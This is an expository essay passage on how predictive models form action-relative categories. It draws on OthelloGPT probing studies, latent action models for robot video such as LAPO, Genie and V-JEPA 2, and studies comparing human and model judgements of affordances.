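*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests which boards a network treats as alike when it learns something new. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 examples. Because the labels follow no pattern, the way the network extends them to other games shows which boards it groups together. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. The test used 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, so that checking which squares had been played would not be enough to identify the board.

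They scored how well each network distinguished different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer, the type of network used in OthelloGPT, scored 0.625 when two boards allowed different next moves but 0.458 when they allowed the same ones. Four other types of network showed gaps in the same direction, from 0.09 to 0.28. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

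The legal moves are what the current player can do, so the networks partly group boards by the affordances they offer that player. An ideal predictor would also separate some boards with the same legal moves. Under random play, such boards have the same probabilities for the next move, but may have different probabilities for later moves. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe causal states as the result of repeatedly splitting groups of histories, first by the probabilities of the next observation, then by those of the next two, and so on. Grouping boards by legal moves is the first step in this series.

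A simpler test by Vafa and colleagues shows the difference clearly. A marker moves at random along a line of five positions, stepping left, stepping right or staying put. The three middle positions allow all three moves. From position 2, the sequence "right, right" has probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, but from position 4 it is impossible because the second step would leave the line. An ideal predictor therefore distinguishes all five positions. The transformer distinguished positions with the same legal moves less well than positions with different legal moves, scoring 0.626 against 0.710.

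The training method may be partly responsible. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues mathematically that training a network to predict one step ahead makes it treat situations as similar mainly when they agree on that step. The paper also argues that training the network to predict several steps at once can extend this to situations whose longer futures agree.

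These results are harder to reconcile with the near-perfect board representation that Nanda and colleagues found, but the two teams tested different networks for different things. A probe shows that information is present, and the edits showed that OthelloGPT uses it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it has only a few examples of a new task. Their transformer separated boards less well after learning Othello (0.624) than an untrained copy did (0.843). Learning to predict moves seems to have made the network rely less on some differences between boards when learning a new task, even if it still held information about them.

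### Other rules and other players

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) varied the rules of Othello. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs leave the board, and players may move next to any of their own discs. Linear probes could still decode whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every variant. When a single network was trained on two games, probes from one game could be used to edit its representation of the board in the other almost as well as probes made for that game. The network's representations of the two games differed mainly where the rules led to different boards.

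Another variant kept the rules but shuffled the names of the squares. A network trained on both naming schemes learned the same structure under each, but represented it along different directions. The similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.03 before Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to line up with the other, and 0.98 afterward. Random directions treated in the same way reached 0.68.

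OthelloGPT represents illegal moves even though its training games contain none. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify the type of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs or playing out of turn. The network still gives illegal moves some probability, which rises to 7.1 per cent near the end of a game.

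Random play makes this kind of learning possible because, over 20 million games, a random player tries nearly every legal move in common types of position, so a move that never occurs there is probably illegal. Experts also avoid moves that are legal but bad, so a model trained on their games has less evidence for telling bad moves from illegal ones, just as films of careful drivers contain little evidence of where a car would skid.

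Cao and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Vafa and others that a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. This can be reasonable for a pure predictor, because an opening may reveal something about the players and what they tend to do next. But replacing even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid, which suggests it had not fully learned the rules.

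Othello is a good place to look for action-relative categories, because every item in the data is an action and a model has little else to learn from. A model trained on film of a street has much to learn from besides actions, since leaves and shadows change far more often than anyone tries a door.

### A recording in which nobody acts

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

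The causal-state rule explains part of this failure. In these simulations, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so a light planet and a heavy one on the same orbit have nearly the same future. Separating them would barely improve an ideal predictor's forecasts. A spacecraft trying to push the planets off course would get very different results from each, so it would have to distinguish them by mass. But the model also did badly in a version with two bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion, so the network learned less than it could have from its data.

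### Networks that keep more or less than they need

The three rules describe an ideal learner with exact probabilities. If the cleaner tried a handle on only one day in 10,000, the causal-state rule would still separate the two kinds of morning, but a real network would gain almost no accuracy from separating them and might never learn to. Requiring exact equality is also too strict in practice, since it treats two locks that open with probabilities 0.900 and 0.901 as different. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* therefore replaces the yes-or-no rule of bisimulation with a measure of how far apart two states are.

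Networks can also keep information that they do not use, so a probe can find a category that does not affect a network's output. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a probe can read the board state from single-layer Othello networks, but editing that state does not change the predicted moves to match. The edits did so in a four-layer network.

OthelloGPT sometimes seems to predict legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, it often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes can read the whole board. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough.

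The findings also depend on the type of network. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks that learned to predict a walker heading for a target on a grid. The best prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the target and the time remaining. A transformer first extracted this information and then turned it into a prediction. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update a running memory, predicted equally well but did not extract this information in a separate stage.

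## How actions are inferred from recordings, and what is missed

Latent action models try to infer the motor commands that are missing from a video. For each pair of successive observations, the model infers a variable, called the latent action, that represents the action taken between them. If the method worked on every recording, a model could learn sensorimotor contingencies from video alone, but its success depends on what else changes during the recording.

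### Two networks and a small code

Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang introduced a design that many later models follow, LAPO (latent action policies), in *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023). It trains two networks together. The first, called the inverse dynamics model, receives two successive frames, o and o′, and compresses the difference between them into a small code, z. The second, the forward dynamics model, receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame, giving ô′:

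z = I(o, o′)

ô′ = F(o, z)

Training adjusts both networks to make the squared difference between ô′ and o′ as small as possible.

The code passed from the first network to the second has to be small, because otherwise the first network could copy the whole second frame into it. If the code holds only a few numbers, it is best used for information that the second network cannot infer from the first frame. Suppose a film shows a robot arm moving left or right above a table where nothing else changes. The first frame already shows the table, the cup and the arm, so the only missing information is which way the arm moved and how far. A single number can carry that, so training may produce a code close to the robot's command, even though neither network was given the commands.

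The code's scale and sign are arbitrary, so +2 might mean left or right. LAPO deals with this in two further stages. First, a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame alone, which means it imitates the actor in latent actions. The system then learns to translate codes into commands from a small set of recordings with known actions. True actions are used only in this last stage, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) describes.

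*Genie* (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on unlabelled internet videos to generate scenes that a user can control by choosing a latent action at each frame. The latent actions have no labels, so users have to find out what each one does by trying it, like O'Regan and Noë's engineers with their unlabelled levers.

### A code that records the light

Most films contain exogenous changes, which the actor did not cause. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied how these affect the code, using a version of the method simple enough to solve exactly. Each observation is a list of numbers, and both networks are linear, so they can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. The next observation is

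o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change caused by the agent's action and ε is the exogenous change. If neither depends on the current observation, training amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε. This is a standard statistical method for finding the directions along which data vary most. A code of k numbers captures the k directions with the greatest variance, and the remaining prediction error equals the variance in all the others. The method makes no distinction between q and ε.

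Suppose the arm's movements change the observation along one direction with variance 1. Clouds passing the window change the light, which shifts the observation along an unrelated, perpendicular direction with variance 4. The code has room for one number:

| What the code records | Variance captured | Error left over |
|---|---|---|
| The arm | 1 | 4 |
| An equal mixture of arm and light | 2.5 | 2.5 |
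| The light | 4 | 1 |

Training therefore produces a code for the light. The only "action" the model infers is the room getting brighter or darker, so a policy that imitates it will learn to predict when clouds will change the light. A code of two numbers would capture the arm as well, but training would not show which part of the code the robot controls. Someone operating the arm could find out with Poincaré's test, but a model trained on recordings can't move the arm to run it.

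Zhang and colleagues simulated a larger case, in which both the agent's actions and the disturbances had eight dimensions. When the disturbances had a quarter of the variance of the agent's effects, the code captured the actions first. When they had four times the variance of those effects, it captured the disturbances first, and no code size excluded them. Random noise spread evenly across all the sensors did little harm, because its variance is the same in every direction.

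The outcome also depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying the readings that show the arm by three would raise their variance from 1 to 9, and the code would then represent the arm instead of the light, even though nothing in the room had changed.

Skilled actors cause a different problem. If a robot reaches for a cup whenever it sees one, the second network can learn to predict the reach from the sight of the cup, so the code need not include the movement. The code then contains only the part of the robot's behaviour that can't be predicted from the current frame. In the simulations, the code contained less information about the actions when the actor's behaviour was more predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend recordings of varied, exploratory behaviour.

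These results come from a linear model, in which changes add together. Some real changes don't combine this way, such as a shadow crossing a moving arm, and deep networks can compute far more than weighted sums. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a modified form of LAPO recovers a suitable representation of the actions under certain conditions. But the basic difficulty also applies to nonlinear networks, because any network that has to predict the whole next frame through a narrow code reduces its error most by encoding whatever contributes most to that error.

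### Appearance in the code, and three remedies

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, found a similar weakness in LAPA, a latent action model for robot video. They used pairs of clips in which two different-looking robots made the same movement. The first network received a frame of one robot followed by a frame of the other, and produced a code. The second network received the frame of the first robot and this code, and predicted a frame that looked more like the second robot. A code that described only the movement would have led it to predict the first robot in its new position. The model had therefore encoded the change from one robot to the other as part of the action, although no robot could make that change by acting.

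Lee and colleagues analysed three kinds of remedy. The first is to change the input. How much an exogenous change matters depends on how often it happens and how much it alters the input. Engineers can therefore replace raw pixels with features from an encoder such as DINOv2, a network pretrained on images. These features often reflect objects more than background clutter. The encoder determines which changes count as large, much like the change of units in the arm example.

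The second approach is to make the code predict something that the background hardly affects. This can be the true action, for the few clips where it is known, or optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moved. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, labelling the actions in 1 per cent of the data was enough for the code to capture them despite strong disturbances. Their proof that labels help assumes that the agent's effects and the disturbances lie along separate directions.

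The third requires two recordings of the same event under different conditions, for example from two cameras. The code inferred from one recording has to help predict the next frame in the other, so it keeps changes that both recordings share.

On recordings of a real robot arm, all three remedies removed the confusion between robots, but they differed in how well the hand's movement could be recovered from the code. On a scale where 1 is no better than always guessing the average, the error fell from 0.42 without a remedy to 0.36 with paired recordings, 0.32 with DINOv2 and 0.12 with action labels. None of the models did better than guessing on the hand's rotation or the gripper. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small scale of training. But closing a gripper also changes very little of the picture, even though it determines whether the robot picks up the cup.

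The gains in control were modest. Lee and colleagues made the colours and camera angle drift in recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running cheetah. A policy based on ordinary latent actions had a normalised score of 0.05, which the remedies raised to between 0.15 and 0.18. Optical flow, which needs no action labels, gave the highest score. *Segment to Focus* (2026) also addresses how to ignore distracting changes without labels.

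Other recent systems build in assumptions about which changes an action is likely to cause. *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) derives the code from changes in depth and image features instead of whole frames. A passing cloud changes the brightness of a cup but not its distance from the camera, so using depth should make the code less sensitive to lighting. *ReLAP* (Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues, 2026) infers four latent actions in a row and builds each prediction on the previous one. The predicted result of reaching must then be a position from which the arm can begin to grasp. In *Hierarchical Latent Action Model*, Kim, Pinto and Kim (2026) argue that most latent actions cover only brief movements, and group them into longer skills of varying length.

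All three systems learn from video without action labels and then need labelled demonstrations to control a robot. Liu and colleagues state that their codes summarise visual changes and are not robot commands. When they used only a tenth of the available labelled demonstrations, adding unlabelled video improved the results. Praveen and colleagues used about 11 million video clips and 2,000 labelled demonstrations, and their robot succeeded in 97.9 per cent of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks and 70.0 per cent when they altered the conditions. Kim and colleagues reached a 94 per cent success rate on long tasks after training on videos of people, 90 per cent after training on videos of robots and 67 per cent with neither. Video evidently reduces the amount of action data a robot needs, even when the video shows people.

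### When actions change little of the picture

Supplying the true actions throughout training does not always prevent the problem. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to turn each frame into an embedding and to predict the next embedding from the current one and the action taken. The same design succeeds in 98 per cent of trials on a well-known test in which a disc pushes a large T-shaped block. In a new test with several small objects, it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials.

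Random actions changed 0.37 per cent of the picture at each step in the new test, compared with 0.64 per cent in the old one. The network predicted its own embeddings well while ignoring the disc and the objects, and Strohm and colleagues could not recover the position of either from the embeddings. When they changed the simulation so that actions affected more of the picture, the same design succeeded in 53 per cent of trials.

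They also improved the original model by adding a second training task, inferring the action from two successive embeddings. This raised average success from 0.3 to 35 per cent. The model now moved the disc to a target almost every time, but it completed only 16 per cent of the hard pushing tasks and none of the hardest. When the researchers shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the frames, the extra task gave no benefit. The model had received the correct actions from the start, but it tracked their effects only when training required it to.

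### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

Another approach leaves actions out of the first stage and adds real ones later. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video. During training, the model predicts embeddings of hidden parts of a clip, so it does not have to reproduce every leaf or blade of grass. With a small classifier added, the encoder could predict a cook's actions one second ahead better than earlier systems designed for that task.

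The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm that people operated by remote control. That is roughly one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video. Each action is seven numbers that describe changes in the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of the gripper. The network learns to predict the next embedding from the current one and the action.

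A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The system samples 800 possible actions, predicts the result of each, and refines its choice over ten rounds to bring the predicted embedding as close as possible to that of the goal picture. The robot carries out the chosen action, and the process starts again. Planning each action takes 16 seconds.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learns to imitate demonstrations directly:

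| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Picking up and placing the cup succeeded more often than just grasping it, perhaps because the robot received two intermediate pictures for the longer task and only a final one for the grasp. The box was difficult because the gripper had to open wide enough to fit around it. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings, so more action data does not explain why V-JEPA 2-AC did better. But the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to measure how much the video helped.

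The camera had to be positioned carefully because commands are relative to the robot's base, which was often out of view, so the network could not always infer which direction on the screen was "forward". The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one. This is a practical case of the ambiguity that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues identified. A robot might resolve it by making a few test movements and learning from them.

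Planning many steps ahead was also hard, because errors build up from one prediction to the next and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained the successor to this system on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions from 12 types of robot, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. The encoder is again trained on video and then frozen. The robot can now pick up and place objects using a single goal picture, and prediction errors fall predictably as training compute increases. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

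Adapting an existing model to a new setting can take much less data. *World Action Planner* (2026) reports success rates of 70 and 60 per cent on two real-robot tasks after fine-tuning a world model on ten exploratory recordings. The model also correctly predicted how the robot would place a can that was not in those recordings.

Human video can also show a robot what to do after a mistake. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), the robot demonstrations came from experts. After a failed grasp, two comparison policies kept the gripper closed because they had not learned to open it and try again. The policy that had also trained on human videos, in which people often grasp repeatedly, opened the gripper at once and made another attempt. But it picked up a banana in only about half of ten trials, no better than one of the comparison policies.

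The frozen encoder is the most informative part of V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA for studying action-relative categories. If it had discarded the difference between a cup within the gripper's reach and one just beyond it, the robot data in the second stage could not have restored that difference. Passive training evidently kept enough information for a body it was not designed for. But this body was a fairly easy case, since a gripper picks up cups much as a hand does. The video also contained plenty of human action, partly because Assran and colleagues filtered YouTube clips for scenes resembling those in human activity datasets.

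### Learning how to experiment

A model can also learn from recordings how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent to imitate an expert's experiments on causal systems of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The expert changed each variable in turn and watched what happened to the rest. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best intervention. The agent saw thousands of these episodes but performed no experiments during training.

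D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the training systems. The researchers then tested the agent on systems where E depended mainly on D. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the link and used it to get a nearly optimal result. Its choices matched the expert strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of E. When the agent could observe the test systems but not intervene in them, it failed to generalise in this way.

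A second agent faced ten variables and received a cue showing which five mattered. It learned to experiment on only those five, even when they had never appeared together in training.

Explanations helped in a harder task, where an object earned a reward for being unique in colour, shape or texture, and the agent had to discover which. In some training data, the rewarded object was unique in all three ways, so the agent could not tell which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations later chose by the property the explanations mentioned, whether shape or texture. Lampinen and colleagues obtained a related result with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples in which only two of the three properties mattered, it could work out that the third mattered in a new problem, provided the examples included explanations or reasoning.

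Unlike the pure video models, these agents received the expert's actions along with the observations, and the researchers had already divided the world into variables that the agent could set. The causal systems were also small and contained no loops. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a report of an experiment still gives readers evidence from an intervention, and that the internet contains many such reports. They do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

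Microscope AI would have missed the D-to-E link if it had been applied to the agent's network before the test, because the agent had not yet learned of the link. The network contained a method for finding such links, and the agent could use this one after five experiments. Similarly, a passively trained model might contain no category suited to a magnetic coil but form one soon after gaining control of a coil.

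### A sensor stream with no actor

In all these recordings, somebody or something acts. By contrast, a station that measures the Earth's magnetic field and radio noise may run for years without anyone affecting its readings. One could still train a latent action model on those readings. In Zhang and colleagues' equation, q would be zero and the code would capture the main directions of ε. The inferred "actions" might be the arrival of a solar storm or the change from day to night. A user could steer a simulation with these codes, as in *Genie*, but they need not correspond to anything that a person or machine can do.

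They might also merge changes that an agent could separate. Suppose that in the recordings, every solar storm that raises the magnetic reading by 1 unit also raises the radio reading by 2, and nothing else changes either reading. A one-number code will represent both as a single quantity, the strength of the storm. If someone then switches on a magnetic coil beside the station, raising the magnetic reading by 1 and leaving the radio reading unchanged, the closest match the code can produce is a rise of 0.2 in the magnetic reading and 0.4 in the radio reading. The model therefore treats the coil as a weak storm. Adding a second number to the code would not reliably help, because the two readings never change independently in the recordings, so representing them separately would not reduce the training error.

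The remedies for ordinary video are less useful here. Labeling actions isn't possible because there are none to label. A second station could help remove instrument faults, but both stations would record the same storms. An encoder trained on photographs is little help in deciding which magnetic changes to ignore. Somebody also has to decide how heavily to weight magnetic changes relative to radio noise, and that choice can determine which "action" the model learns first.

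A latent action describes a way in which the readings change, but it is not yet an action-relative category. A category also needs a boundary, such as the storm strength beyond which a coil can no longer cancel the storm's effect. These readings include no attempts that would reveal such a boundary, unlike the example of the office doors, which a cleaner tried. If a real coil later became available, its operators could record some of its effects and check whether the model's codes predicted the commands they had sent. If the codes did not predict them, the operators would have to add recordings of the coil to the training data, because translating the existing codes cannot restore a difference that the model has discarded.

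## Human affordances in models trained on text and images

Most large models learn from text and photographs full of human action, so they should learn a good deal about what human bodies can do. Researchers can check a model's answers by asking people the same questions. The results also matter for other bodies, such as robots, because a model that has learned to judge by human size and strength may misjudge what a robot can lift or climb.

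### A drop at the size of a human body

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, looked for a size at which people start to use objects differently. They showed 528 people in China pictures of 24 inanimate objects, ranging from things that fit in one hand to an aeroplane, and asked which objects suited each of 14 actions, such as grasping, throwing and sitting. For each object, they calculated the percentage of people who thought it suited each action. Two objects have similar affordances if their percentages rise and fall together across the actions.

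The researchers sorted the objects into size classes and correlated each class with the next. The correlations were mostly above 0.45, but fell to about zero between a class averaging 77 centimetres on the diagonal and one averaging 146. People mainly grasp, hold and throw objects below this boundary, and sit or stand on those above it.

To find out whether the boundary depends on the body, Feng and colleagues asked other people to answer as if they were the size of a cat or an elephant. The drop moved towards smaller objects for the imaginary cats and towards larger ones for the imaginary elephants, although the elephant result fell just short of statistical significance. Imagination alone produced these shifts, since none of these people had ever had a body of either size.

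Four language models answered the same questions about people's use of the objects, with words in place of pictures. GPT-4 showed a drop at the same place as people, but it was smaller and only just significant (p = 0.046, against 0.015 for people). GPT-3.5 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061), and the older and much smaller models BERT and GPT-2 showed no reliable drop.

eLife published the reviews with Feng and colleagues' paper, and its editors rated the findings "valuable" but the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer of the final version objected that 24 objects and 14 actions are too few to establish a general principle, and that size correlates with other properties that could explain the drop. The same reviewer rejected the claim that the imagination experiment shows causation, because different people imagined the cat and the elephant and the groups may have differed from the start.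 In the first round, a reviewer worried, apparently because of a misunderstanding, that the researchers had excluded 80 per cent of their participants before analysing the imagined bodies. The researchers had recruited a separate group of 139 and excluded the 39 who imagined a height within the human range.

The result depends as much on the choice of actions as on the choice of objects. The 14 actions came from a collection of videos of human activities and include both hand actions and whole-body actions. The drop at one metre marks the size at which hand actions give way to whole-body actions. If the list had instead contained actions a crane can perform, there would be no reason to expect a drop at that size.

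Feng and colleagues also concluded that only objects within the body's size range have affordances, based partly on brain scans of 12 people looking at four kinds of object. But their participants judged that large objects were good for sitting and standing on, which are affordances by Gibson's definition.

For the language models, the most important objection is that people mostly write about ordinary human behaviour, so GPT-4's boundary may just reflect the statistics of its text. Feng and colleagues largely agree, and suggest that the models see objects through a "human prism". We would expect a model to get human categories this way, since a passive predictor's categories are relative to whoever acts in its data. But the experiment doesn't show whether the boundary is fixed in the model or changes depending on whose body is being considered, because only people received the instructions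 about cats and elephants.

### Newer models and ordinary photographs

In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that accept both pictures and text, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were comparable to GPT-4, which dates from 2023, or later. The models and 2,043 people completed 15 tasks about 40 photographs that had never been public, so no model could have trained on them. Three tasks concerned affordances: listing what someone might do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and saying where one would sit to rest. The others covered general knowledge, sensory experience, emotional responses and predictions.

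Many of these tasks have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how closely the models' answers resembled people's. They converted every answer to an embedding and calculated

HCD = (d − L) / (U − L)

Here d is the distance between the model's answers and the human ones, L is the usual distance between one person's answer and other people's answers about the same photograph, and U is the typical distance between answers about quite different photographs. If L is 0.2, U is 0.7 and d is 0.3, the score is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. A score of 0 means the model differs from people no more than they differ from one another, and a score of 1 means its answers are as far from the human ones as if they were about a quite different photograph.

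Affordance answers scored 0.18 higher than the average for the other four groups of tasks, which makes them the least human-like. Better prompts improved the answers about emotions, sensations and the future but had no detectable effect on those about affordances. About 6 per cent of the affordance scores were above 1, compared with about 1 per cent for general knowledge, although the share was even higher for sensory tasks.

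Rosenberg and colleagues also report that newer models were no better at affordances, but the evidence for this is weak. Newer models tended to score higher, by an estimated 0.02 for each step on the researchers' scale of release dates, with a range of uncertainty from roughly zero to 0.06. For emotional tasks, where they do report progress, the estimate was 0.039, with a range from about 0.01 to 0.07. These ranges overlap so much that the study cannot show whether models are improving more slowly at affordances than at emotional tasks. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

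Another weakness of the score is that it measures resemblance to people, not correctness. If most people would sit on the bench, a model that recommends an equally comfortable low wall scores worse. Models also wrote about four times as many words as people, but they did so on every kind of task, so length alone does not explain why they scored worst on affordances.

Two follow-up experiments tested possible causes of the gap between models and people. In one, a researcher replaced each photograph with a detailed written description that included distances, such as an altar about 25 metres away and up two shallow stairs. This should have helped if the models had simply failed to extract the layout from the photograph, but the average score of six models on the walking and sitting tasks worsened from 0.16 to 0.22. People who received only the descriptions scored 0.11, so the text contained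 much of what they needed. In the other experiment, the prompt stated that the model was standing where the camera was, which helped a little, mostly with sitting. The gap on these two tasks is modest, however, because a score of 0.16 is fairly close to the human range.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people leave affordances out of captions because they are too obvious to mention. Someone who posts a picture of a kitchen chair rarely adds that a person could sit on it. The researchers compared two collections of about 12 million captions each with WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. The captions mentioned spatial relations, such as a path through a forest, at least as often as WikiHow did. But they hardly ever addressed the reader as "you", while WikiHow did so more often by over 90 percentage points. This difference may reflect the style of instructions more than affordances,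 and models learn from recipes and repair manuals as well as captions. The researchers also doubt that missing text is the whole explanation, and think that some of the knowledge may require experience moving around in three dimensions.

### Six ways of moving through a scene

Brain scans offer another way to compare people with models, because they do not depend on how anyone phrases an answer. Bartnik and colleagues (2025), in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*, showed people photographs of indoor and outdoor places and asked how they could move through them. The choices were walking, swimming, climbing, cycling, driving and boating, the last three of which need a vehicle, according to the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025). People recognise at a glance that a road is wide enough for a car, even though the width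 needed depends on the car rather than on their own bodies.

The answers sorted the places into distinct groups that differed along at least three dimensions, rather than along a single scale from easy to difficult terrain. Places that allow the same kinds of movement produced similar patterns of activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond most to scenes. Bartnik and colleagues could not explain this similarity by the objects, surface materials or type of scene in the pictures. The patterns also appeared when people in the scanner did a task unrelated to movement.

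The researchers then compared people's judgements and brain activity with the internal activity of image networks. Networks trained to name objects or scenes, or to perform other visual tasks, matched human groupings of places by affordance less well than human groupings by objects. Training networks directly on affordance labels and using embeddings of text about affordances both gave a closer match to people's judgements, but no model matched people completely. According to the University of Amsterdam, the comparison included GPT-4.

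Iris Groen, who led the team, attributes the difference to experience of the physical world, which models lack because they "only exist in a computer". The experiment does not test this explanation against a simpler one, that most of the networks had never had to distinguish places by how people move through them. A network can learn to label pictures "lake" without distinguishing lakes with a gentle shore from lakes surrounded by cliffs. The improvement after training on affordance labels at least partly supports the simpler explanation. But those labels came from people, so the network could learn the results of bodily experience without having any. The remaining gap might come from the lack of a body, too few labels or the design of the networks.

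### Handles, blades and imaginary hands

An image model may contain information about affordances that its ordinary output never shows. In *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) looked for this information in several widely used networks. They left each network unchanged and trained one simple layer on top of it to mark which parts of a tool suit each of seven uses. On a knife, the layer should mark the blade for cutting and the handle for holding.

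Networks that had done better in earlier tests of three-dimensional geometry also produced better affordance maps. Adding estimates of depth and of the direction each surface faces improved CLIP and SigLIP most. Both learn by matching pictures with captions, and their features mainly reflect what kind of thing is in the picture. DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions, gained little, probably because its features already contained much of this geometry. The comparison doesn't establish that better geometry causes better affordance maps, because it covers only six networks, which differ in many other ways.

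In a further test, the researchers took a small image patch showing the handle of a mug and searched other pictures for regions to which DINOv3, a later network of the same family, gave similar features. When only ring-like shapes were visible, the network responded to all of them, whatever their colour or material. When the whole objects were visible, it responded much more weakly to rings that were not part of a cup.

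This result is relevant to categories that would suit a body unlike ours. A robot with a hook might be able to pick up anything with a ring on it, so its useful category would be rings in general. The network contains something close to that category, but information about what the object is to people largely suppresses it. Someone who tested the network only with photographs of complete household objects could conclude that it lacked the broader category.

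Image generators provide information about actions as well as shapes. Flux generates pictures from written descriptions, and its attention maps show which regions of the picture each word influences most. Zhang, Li and Zhang gave an editing version of Flux a picture of an object and an instruction such as "add a hand to hold the knife". They used the verb's map to predict where the action takes place. The maps for verbs such as "hold" and "cut" highlighted plausible points of contact, sometimes even when the generator failed to draw the hand.

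The researchers compared these maps with human ones and tried combining them with the object parts found by DINOv3:

| Method | Mismatch with human maps (lower is better) | Overlap with human maps (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb maps from Flux alone | 1.825 | 0.271 |
| Verb maps combined with object parts | 1.493 | 0.326 |
| LOCATE, trained on pictures of people using objects | 1.405 | 0.372 |

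The combination came fairly close to LOCATE without any training specifically for affordances. To draw convincing pictures of people using things, a network evidently has to learn where their hands go. But the prompts specified a hand, and the human maps show where people touch things, so the test covers only human affordances. A prompt for an electromagnet lifting the knife would be a better test of affordances for other bodies. The verb map would have to move from the handle to the steel blade, and the generator would have had far fewer pictures of magnets lifting knives to learn this from.

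### Robots described in words

In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) described six non-humanoid robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each robot was a cylinder 30 centimetres wide and 50 high that could move across a floor, and each had a different tool. One could scoop up objects weighing less than a kilogram and no wider than 30 centimetres, while others could push, cut or lift. The models received pictures of 100 objects, some from a real robot's camera and others from a video generator, and listed what each robot could do with them. People labelled the correct answers. For comparison, the models also answered for a humanoid robot with the same abilities as a person.

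The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

Gemini did best on the unfamiliar robots, with an average score of 0.5. A model could get this score by finding 35 of 100 possible actions and adding 5 impossible ones, since 70 / (70 + 5 + 65) is 0.5. The real results were similar, with few false alarms and many misses for most robots. The models were better at ruling actions out than at finding everything an unusual body could do, which makes them less useful for discovering new affordances.

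Claude and GPT-5 scored only 0.53 and 0.51 for the humanoid, and Gemini scored 0.36. Jones and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards common human actions, because the models suggested throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy and often left out pushing. But the researchers had told the models that this robot could do whatever a person can, so throwing a ball was a sensible answer, even though the scoring counted only pushing, picking up and lifting. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understand human bodies.

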